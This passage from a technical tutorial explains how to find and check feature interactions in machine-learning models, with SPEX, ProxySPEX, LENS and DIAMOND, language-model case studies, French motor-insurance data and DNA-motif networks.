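| Sentiment of film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 256–511 words | 0.44 | not feasible | 0.48 |
| Questions about several articles | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

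Including interactions clearly improves the predictions, but only slightly for questions that need counting or arithmetic, where SPEX explains about half of the variance. Scoring all the pairs, where feasible, did nearly as well as SPEX on the longer inputs and slightly better in one case.

This test also favours methods fitted to prompts with many words missing. Shapley values for single words had an $R^2$ of −17.31 on the longest reviews, partly because they are meant to divide up the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty prompt, not to predict the outputs for partial prompts. Because the test uses partial prompts, a high $R^2$ is only weak evidence about what happens when someone changes two or three words of the full prompt.

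### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are still too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number about tenfold:

1. Mask random sets of words and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the output from which words were kept.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. In two tasks, about 200 were enough to predict the outputs almost as well as the complete set did.
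4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, estimate the sizes of these coefficients again by regression.

The third step needs no further queries. At each split, the calculation combines the two branches' coefficients for each set of words, assigning half their sum to that set and half their difference to the set plus the word at the split. Suppose a tree for the patient scores splits on the first condition and then on the second. The branch without the first condition has leaves of 10 and 13, which give a constant of 11.5 and a coefficient of −1.5 for the second condition. The other branch has leaves of 15 and 30, which give 22.5 and −7.5. The constant for the whole tree is $(11.5 + 22.5)/2 = 17$, and the coefficient for the pair is $(-1.5 + 7.5)/2 = 3$, as before.

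The trees are fitted to the language model's outputs, so their coefficients describe the language model only as accurately as the trees approximate it.

Trees work well here because important interactions are usually hierarchical. Butler and colleagues took the sets of words with the largest SPEX coefficients and removed one word at a time from each set. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. A model can show this pattern without having separate interactions at every order. For example, if an output is 1 only when four particular words are all present, the hierarchy is perfect because the coefficients of all 16 subsets of those words have the same size.

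The trees fail on a different kind of function. Butler and colleagues generated one from ten random sets of five words, with no coefficients for any smaller set. Splitting on any single word then leaves the same average output on both sides, so a tree, which chooses one split at a time, has no basis for choosing its first split.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves on ProxySPEX with a method called ProxySHAP, which calculates Shapley, Banzhaf and related scores directly from the trees' leaves. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the tree, while the Fourier calculation can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' mistakes. It estimates the interactions in the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, then adds these to the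 scores.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. In some tabular tests, the model being explained consisted of boosted trees, which gives a tree surrogate an advantage, but ProxySHAP also did better on neural networks.

The correction doesn't always help. For interactions of order $k$ among $n$ features, its random error grows roughly with $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of queries. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is far above $n^{k-1}$. For triples in a 100-word prompt, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 queries. When they explained how a model matches images to captions, with 60 to 72 features, using the correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement.

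### The altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study an error made by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that it no longer posed a dilemma. In their version, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, and the reader stands near a lever that could switch its direction. Pulling the lever might cause physical strain, because the reader hasn't stretched. The model had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever". The correct answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

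The researchers masked words and measured the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". The two instances of "trolley" had the most negative single-word Shapley values. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among the two instances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the trolley problem.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with readable text. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate almost to zero.

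The follow-up is good evidence that the single-word scores were misleading, since an analyst who relied on them would have changed the wrong word. It is weaker evidence for the four-way interaction, because the follow-up would have produced the same two results if "lever" alone had caused the error. Separating these explanations requires testing all 16 combinations of keeping or replacing the four words, including versions that replace only "lever" or only "pulling".

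A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, made the same mistake at a similar rate, answering correctly 11.8% of the time on the same text, but it relied on different combinations of words. One of its strongest interactions was among the words "you haven't yet" in the sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever and should have made the correct answer easier.

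### Attention heads as features

The same methods work when the features are parts of the model. Each layer of a language model runs several copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues took three neighbouring layers at a time, or 96 heads, and set random selections of them to zero. The output they measured was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They collected 5,000 results for each group of layers, each taking about 1.7 seconds.

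They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove, and tested the reduced models on the remaining 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those reduced with a lasso, which scores each head separately. In the early layers, the heads' effects were mostly additive. In later layers, interactions accounted for much more of the variation, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

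Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, show that finding important heads doesn't always require interactions. They removed random sets of heads, measured accuracy on mathematics questions, and fitted a lasso to the results. Removing the five heads that the lasso ranked highest in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 evaluations, lowered accuracy by 41.1 percentage points, compared with 41.9 points for the five that ProxySPEX found using 500. The comparison isn't quite even, because ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads and the lasso all 1,024, but ProxySPEX also had only a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues had used.

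Both results can be true because the tasks differ. A lasso is enough to find five heads with large effects of their own. Predicting what happens after the removal of many heads is harder, because their effects may not add. For example, in Bair and colleagues' own data, two heads in an early layer are important for many tasks, and removing either one lowers mathematics accuracy by about 81 points. Removing both can lower it by at most 100 points, not 162, so the double difference must be at least 62 points. Bair and colleagues set such heads aside and assume additivity only for heads that serve a particular task.

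### How far the sparsity assumption holds

SPEX fails if a model has many interactions of similar size, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Several studies suggest that this is uncommon. They describe the output differently, using AND interactions, which take effect only if all their words are present, and OR interactions, which take effect if at least one is. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number of interactions at 50 to 150 per input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a few interactions are much stronger than the rest in a dozen models, based on 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset.

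Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on all masked versions of a question with little error. One of their questions has 13 words, including the answer options. Its 8,192 masked versions give 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions, and even 3% of these is about 490, too many for a person to read.

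Part of the theoretical support is weaker than it looks. Qin and colleagues cite a theorem that AND interactions can match the output for every masked prompt exactly. But they can do this for any function, even a table of random numbers, because there are as many interactions as outputs. Other theorems do predict sparsity, but according to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, they assume, among other conditions, that the network does not rely on interactions of extremely high order, so they can't be evidence that such interactions are absent.

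Random masks are also poor at revealing large interactions. Suppose a model changes its answer only when 20 particular words are all present. Only about one in a million random masks keeps all 20. The effect would almost certainly not appear in SPEX's 43,008 queries or in the 10,000 test masks, so $R^2$ could be nearly perfect even if the surrogate misses it. But the effect is present in the full prompt, and masking any one of the 20 words would remove it. An analyst can look for such cases with little extra computation by also querying versions of the prompt with only one or two words masked and checking whether the surrogate predicts those outputs.

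Some researchers regard high-order interactions as noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the interactions a model loses early in fine-tuning tend to be high-order, that about half raise the output and half lower it, and that they are less likely to appear in other models. This may justify ignoring them in a study of what language models have in common, but a list of the interactions one model relies on should still include those that no other model shares.

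A short list of interactions can also change with small details of the prompt. Qin and colleagues compared interactions under pairs of templates that had the same meaning but differed in details such as "Answers" and "ANSWERS". They called an interaction unstable if its sign reversed or its size more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their examples, 60% to 80% of strong interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. When the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% of strong interactions stayed similar across the models they examined.

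High-order interactions were the least stable. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The measurement method may explain some of this, because an AND interaction among four words adds and subtracts 16 outputs, and one among ten words combines 1,024, so small changes in the outputs can build up. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form partly for this reason, since each of its coefficients is an average.

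Qin and colleagues studied 50 open-weight models and found that interactions were more stable in larger models, in models with instruction training, and when prompts included worked examples. These differences came mainly from interactions among few words, which were already the most stable. Before reporting that a model relies on an interaction, an analyst can repeat the search with several wordings of the prompt and keep only the interactions that appear in most of them.

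## Checking a reported interaction

Suppose an analyst reports that a car insurer's pricing model combines vehicle age with region. This could mean that the model's outputs contain the interaction, that a model trained on new policies would also have it, or that region changes how a vehicle's age affects insurance claims. These three meanings need different checks, and an interaction can pass one and fail another.

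In *Representable but Unlearned*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) make a similar distinction for models that predict how well small RNA molecules switch off genes. They ask whether an explanation describes the fixed model, whether the training computation constrains the effect, and whether the prediction matches a measured effect. They note that a good overall accuracy score is not enough to establish any of the three.

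### Testing extraction methods on known rules

An extraction method can be wrong about the model it examines. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a model whose interactions they already know. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, came close to this by training small neural networks to recognise formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They used three:

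- In the identity language, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not.
- In the bracket language, two kinds of brackets must be properly nested, as in "([])()".
- In the palindrome language, the second half of a string must mirror the first.

A grammar generated the valid strings, and the invalid ones differ from valid strings by a minimal change, such as one wrong bracket. The networks learned to classify every training and test string correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can do this only by following the rule, so its strongest interactions should be between the symbols that the rule connects.

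For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others from weakest (0) to strongest (1) and noted the rank of its true partner. Random scores would give an average rank of about 0.5. The table shows each method's average rank when a vector of zeros replaces removed symbols, followed by its average with the best replacement they tried.

| Method | Identity | Brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
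| Shapley interaction | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Group ablation | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.69 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.72 |
| Hessian (needs no replacement) | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Group ablation is simply the change in output when both symbols are replaced, so it also includes their main effects.

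Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail. That fairly describes the methods' results on the brackets and palindromes, but on the identity language Integrated Hessians scored perfectly when the replacement symbols came from valid strings, and Archipelago did so when they came from invalid ones. With the opposite choice, their scores fell to 0.31 and 0.24.

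Archipelago's trouble with brackets may come from its merging step. Suppose a network returns 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one, and each bracket is replaced by one of the other kind facing the same way. Changing both brackets of a matching pair keeps the string valid, so their double difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Changing one bracket from each of two pairs gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, because the output is already 0 after the first error and stays there after the second. Any two brackets therefore interact, and a method that merges interacting pairs that share a bracket can put the whole string into one set.

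Swapping the kind of bracket gave perfect scores for group ablation and the Shapley interaction score, but the researchers could choose this replacement only because they knew the rule. Drawing replacements from valid strings that match the remaining symbols doesn't require knowing the rule, and it gave both Shapley scores an average of 0.99. This result is harder to interpret because matching brackets also depend on each other in the data, and this method mixes that dependence into the score.

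The replacements ranked differently on a larger model. Jumelet and Zuidema repeated the test on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after training it to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They used the links between each word and its parent in a grammatical parse as the expected interactions. The vector of zeros gave some of the best scores, such as 0.75 for the Shapley interaction. Replacement words drawn together from real text gave group ablation a score of 0.49, although they had given it a perfect score on palindromes. A low score here could also mean that RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than the researchers expected.

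*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) first applies each extraction method directly to a known function, without training a network, so that every error comes from the method and not from what a network has learned. It then repeats the test on models fitted to noisy samples from that function. An analyst can run the first test in a few minutes on a made-up function with the same number and type of features as the real model, using the same replacement values.

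### Changing the features in fresh inputs

Even a method that does well on such tests can be wrong about a particular pair in a particular model. The direct check is to predict what the model will do and then run it:

1. Choose inputs that played no part in the search.
2. Write down the double difference that the reported interaction predicts for each input. If the method gives only an average over the dataset, write down the expected sign and approximate size.
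3. Run the model on the four versions of each input that a double difference requires, leaving all other features as they were.
4. Compute the double difference and compare it with the prediction.
5. Repeat this for some pairs with low scores, to see whether the search missed anything.

This check tests one pair at a time. Kang and colleagues report a surrogate's accuracy on random masks, an overall measure that can be high even if one interaction is wrong.

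Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) included a check of this kind in *LLM GerryMandering*, an audit of 13 open language models. They generated 10,000 fictional people in India with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and asked each model to answer questionnaire items as they would apply to each person. They then fitted an additive regression to the answers and tested 738 pairs of attribute values for joint effects that the regression couldn't explain. On average, 3.0% of the pairs had such an effect.

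They then changed only the two attributes of interest in the person's description. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation, the largest in the main analysis, appeared in all 13 models. They also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models. The main sample had been too small to detect it.

A check for an interaction has to compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. According to Rahul and colleagues, many audits instead report an interaction whenever a combination is further from the reference than either attribute alone. Suppose a model gives women 3 more points for anxiety and Muslims 4 more points for depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points from the reference, which is further than either attribute alone, so this rule reports an interaction where there is none. On data built without interactions,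 the rule gave an average of 66.1 false reports per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the additive comparison. When the researchers planted interactions of known size, the additive comparison found 84% of them, while the rule found 32% even with an improved significance test.

Rahul and colleagues also found that rounding answers to a questionnaire's scale itself creates interactions, and that the wording of the prompt could change an interaction's direction. An analyst should therefore run the check on the output and prompt that the claim concerns. The researchers present their results as facts about what the models attribute to people, not as estimates of discrimination in the world.

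### Training again on separate data

To separate interactions that another training sample would also produce from those that come from noise, Gao and Sun developed LENS, which compares two models trained on separate data:

1. Divide the rows into three equal parts, for discovery, confirmation and evaluation.
2. Train a model on the discovery rows. For each pair of features, compute the partial dependence table and remove the row and column effects, as described earlier. The remaining residuals are the pair's interaction pattern, and their root mean square is its strength.
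3. Fix these patterns and all the thresholds, then train a second model on the confirmation rows with the same algorithm.
4. Compute the second model's residual tables on the evaluation rows and compare them with the first model's patterns.
5. Keep a pair only if the second model reproduces enough of its pattern, after a correction for the number of pairs tested.

The comparison in the fourth step gives a replication ratio. If $r$ is the first model's residual table and $c$ the second model's average table,

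$$\theta = \frac{\langle r, c\rangle}{\langle r, r\rangle}$$

where the brackets mean multiplying two tables cell by cell and averaging the products. The ratio is 1 if the second table is identical to the first, 0.5 if it has the same pattern at half the size, and negative if the pattern is reversed. It can also be zero when both models have strong interactions. The small table from the first section had these residuals, with a strength of 9.4:

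| | First model, $x_2 = 0$ | First model, $x_2 = 1$ | Second model, $x_2 = 0$ | Second model, $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | +6.7 | −6.7 | +10 | −10 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | +6.7 | −6.7 | −10 | +10 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | −13.3 | +13.3 | 0 | 0 |

The invented second model has an interaction with a strength of 8.2, but the products cancel, so the ratio is zero. Both models combine the two features, but in unrelated ways.

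Two models can share an extremely faint pattern, so a high ratio is not enough. LENS multiplies the ratio by the pair's original strength to get the reproduced strength. The reproduced strength must be significantly greater than a quarter of the original strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions. The last threshold, called the strength floor, matters most when the data contain no interactions. When Gao and Sun removed it, neural networks trained on additive data with 50 features produced an average of 403 false pairs. These pairs replicated because the two networks made similar small errors.

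LENS needs the correction because it tests every pair. With 50 features, about 61 of the 1,225 pairs could pass by chance at the usual 5% level. LENS uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false pairs on the final list and remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because they all use the same two models. The analyst's main decision is how small an effect is worth reporting, because the significance level had little influence. Changing it from 0.01 to 0.2 left every list from simulated data the same, while changing the strength floor altered many of them.

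### The French insurance data

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, predicting the logarithm of the claim rate. The results below are from the first of five random splits of the data.

| Pair | Strength in first model | Replication ratio | Reproduced strength | Required strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 0.151 | 78% | 0.118 | 0.038 |
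| Vehicle age and region | 0.060 | 3% | 0.0019 | 0.015 |

Averaged over the five splits, the ratios were 90% and 10%. LENS kept the first pair every time and never kept the second.

The interaction between vehicle age and brand comes mostly from new cars of one brand, called B12 in the data. The first model predicts a claim rate for these cars that is 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand would give, and the second model's prediction is too high by a similar factor to be explained by the separate effects. The records show the same pattern. New B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, while the brand's older cars had only 0.08. Among the other brands, the rate for new cars ranged from 0.10 to 0.19.

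Vehicle age and region had the fifth strongest interaction in the first model, so an analyst who kept the top five would have included it. It consisted mostly of separate corrections for new cars in each region. The second model had corrections of about the same size, but for most regions they didn't match the first model's. Each model learned from only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region.

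A pair can also fail for lack of data, since each model sees only a third of the rows. With 20,000 policies per model, LENS kept an average of 6.6 pairs, and with all the available policies it kept 12.

### Knockoffs and DIAMOND

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, took a different approach to false discoveries. Their method, DIAMOND, adds an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff. For example, a knockoff of blood pressure has the same relation to age and weight as real blood pressure does. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no further information about the outcome once the real features are known.

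DIAMOND trains a new model on the real features and the knockoffs together and scores the interactions between all of them. Any interaction that involves a knockoff is false, so the number of such pairs with high scores indicates how many of the real pairs are false too. For a given cutoff, the estimated share of false discoveries is

$$\frac{N_{\text{one knockoff}} - N_{\text{two knockoffs}}}{N_{\text{real}}}$$

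where each $N$ counts the pairs above the cutoff. If 100 real pairs, 25 pairs with one knockoff and 5 with two knockoffs are above it, the estimate is 20%. The subtraction is necessary because there are twice as many pairs with one knockoff as there are real pairs. If nothing interacted and all pairs were equally likely to score highly, 100 real pairs would come with about 200 pairs of the first kind and 100 of the second, which correctly gives an estimate of 100%.

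This comparison is fair only if false real pairs and knockoff pairs tend to get similar scores. Many interaction scores are higher for features with large main effects, which knockoffs lack. DIAMOND therefore predicts each pair's score from the scores of its two features, subtracts that prediction, and uses only the remainder. Without this step, the method accepted too many false pairs in its developers' tests.

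Gao and Sun compared LENS and DIAMOND on the ten functions used in earlier studies, with boosted trees as the model. LENS found 91% of the "material" interactions, which change the function by at least 2% of its standard deviation, and DIAMOND found 45%. LENS uses the same 2% limit as its minimum strength, so this definition favours it. But LENS still found more of all the true pairs, 62% compared with 31%. None of the pairs LENS reported were false, while 7% of DIAMOND's were, well below the 20% that DIAMOND was set to allow.

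The difference was larger on additive data with 50 features, where any reported pair was false. LENS reported a pair in 10% of runs and DIAMOND in 90%. Most of DIAMOND's false pairs joined two features with main effects, so its adjustment for main effects apparently did not remove them completely.

Both methods train new models, so neither tests a model that is already in use. Someone who knows how the existing model was trained and has enough new data could use that model as the first model in LENS and train only the second. This would test whether the existing model's patterns replicate.

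### Interactions that replicate but are not real

An algorithm can produce the same false interaction on every sample. For example, suppose a tree is fitted to the additive outcome $10A + 5B$ from earlier, with the four combinations of $A$ and $B$ equally common, and it splits on $A$ and then on $B$ only where $A$ is 1. The tree returns 2.5 whenever $A$ is 0, and 10 or 15 when $A$ is 1. Its double difference is 15 − 10 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and more data won't change this if the algorithm always makes the same splits.

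Correlated features have a similar effect. In one of Gao and Sun's simulations, two features interacted, and each had a noisy copy that correlated with it at 0.9. With boosted trees, LENS reported the true pair and two pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs. The false pairs replicated because both models had used the copies for part of the interaction. With neural networks, LENS reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

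A claim about the world therefore needs a comparison with outcomes. In *Look at the Loss*, Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) tested how to make one. They generated 100-letter DNA sequences containing one, both or neither of two motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. The outcome was a count representing the strength of binding. The motifs' effects on this count added up in one dataset and reinforced each other in the other. On each dataset, the researchers trained 45 convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the sequence. They trained one network for each combination of three designs, three strengths of a penalty on large weights, and five random starts.

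To measure the interaction, they replaced each motif alone and then both together with random letters, and computed the double difference. All 45 networks trained on the additive data had much larger interactions between the motifs than between the same positions in shuffled sequences. Earlier studies had used this comparison to decide whether an interaction was real, but using it here would have meant accepting a false interaction in every network.

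### The held-out loss test

Finkelstein and colleagues then tested whether the interaction made predictions more accurate on new sequences:

1. For each held-out sequence with both motifs, calculate the error of the network's prediction.
2. Subtract the interaction from the prediction, which leaves the sum of the separate effects, and calculate the error again.
3. Test whether the errors are larger without the interaction.

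They first used a paired test, which compares the two errors for each sequence. For the data with a real interaction, the test found a benefit in all 45 networks. For the additive data, the results depended on how the networks handled the ends of a sequence. With "valid" padding, where a detector stops at the end, the test correctly found no benefit in 44 of 45 networks. With "same" padding, which adds zeros so that detectors can extend past the end, it did so in only 26 of 45.

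In the other 19 networks, the false interaction did improve predictions, apparently by compensating for errors in the main effects. Suppose the true counts are 0 with neither motif, 100 with either one and 200 with both, and a network predicts 0, 110, 110 and 200. Its double difference is −20. Removing the interaction would change the last prediction from a correct 200 to 220, so the interaction would appear useful in the test even though the true effects are additive.

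An unpaired test, which compares the overall distributions of the two sets of errors, classified all the networks correctly with both kinds of padding. It probably succeeded because it is less sensitive. The false interactions improved predictions only slightly compared with the variation in errors between sequences, while the real interaction was much stronger. In that dataset the expected count was $60q^{3/2}$, where $q$ is the total binding probability. If each motif adds 1 to $q$ and the rest of the sequence adds nothing, one motif gives a count of 60 and two give about 170, for a double difference of about 50. The unpaired test could easily miss a weaker interaction. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that its perfect result may not carry over to other simulations, and recommend checking whether an interaction improves predictions in several network designs.

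### Why the networks learned false interactions

The scale of the output is part of the explanation. The networks learned a transformed count, $2\sqrt{x + 3/8}$, and the researchers converted their predictions back before measuring interactions. Suppose the counts are additive, with 0 for neither motif, 100 for each motif alone and 200 for both. These become about 1.2, 20.0, 20.0 and 28.3, which have a double difference of −10.5. A network must therefore learn a large negative interaction on the transformed scale to be additive in counts. If its prediction for both motifs is too low by 0.3 on that scale, converting back produces a false interaction of about −4 counts.

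Training also left some networks with poor solutions. The networks with the largest false interactions tended to have the largest errors, and removing the interaction often improved their predictions. Interactions also helped more on the training sequences than on new ones, a sign of overfitting.

With "valid" padding, the strongest false interactions involved motifs near the ends of a sequence. A detector whose useful part covers only its first few positions can't line up with a motif at the very end, so Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the networks combined several detectors to compensate. This pattern disappeared with "same" padding, but large false interactions remained.

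### Measuring the four combinations

Where researchers can run experiments, they can measure the double difference directly. Khodagholi and Yousefi used published measurements of small double-stranded RNA molecules, made by combining 15 chemical versions of one strand with 11 of the other. This gives 165 measured molecules and 140 double differences relative to the same reference molecule.

Here an analyst would have made the opposite error by assuming that the network must have learned the measured interactions. The measured double differences were often far from zero, though some of this may be measurement noise, while the network predicted almost no interaction. Its mean squared error was 0.0683, compared with 0.0682 for predicting zero every time. The network's preprocessing made some chemically different molecules identical, reducing the 165 inputs to 90, so it could not have predicted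 all the double differences correctly. But when Khodagholi and Yousefi removed this restriction and retrained the network, the error fell by only 0.000017.

### A failed check does not clear the model

An interaction that doesn't replicate or doesn't match real outcomes still belongs on a list of what an existing model relies on. The first French insurance model adjusted its predictions for new cars by region. The second model's different adjustments are good evidence that the first model's were mostly noise, but an insurer that set prices with the first model would still charge customers according to those adjustments. Across the whole table, the interaction typically changed the predicted claim rate by about 6%.

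The same applies to the interactions in the DNA networks, which Finkelstein and colleagues call false positives. That is the right term for a biologist who wants to know how the proteins behave. But the researchers measured the interactions by changing the motifs and running the networks, so the networks' outputs did depend on the combination of motifs. Like interactions in regions of scarce data, these interactions are in the model even though they are wrong about the world.

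An interaction that passes the first check but fails another may deserve more attention, because it can affect decisions without good reason. The developers can retrain the model without the interaction or collect more data on the combination. Until they change the model, the interaction belongs on the list with a note about which check it failed.

| Claim | Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
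| The model contains the interaction | Change the features separately and together in fresh inputs, and compare the outputs with the predicted double difference | The reported interaction is wrong for those inputs. Correct it, limit it to the inputs where it appears, or remove it from the list |
| Training on new data would produce it again | Train a second model on separate data and test whether it reproduces the pattern at a meaningful strength | The interaction may be noise, too weak for the threshold, or impossible to confirm with the available data. The existing model still has it |
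| It holds in the world | Measure outcomes for all four combinations, or test whether the interaction reduces error on held-out data in several kinds of model | The evidence does not support the interaction as a fact about the world. The existing model still uses it, and its predictions for these combinations may be wrong |
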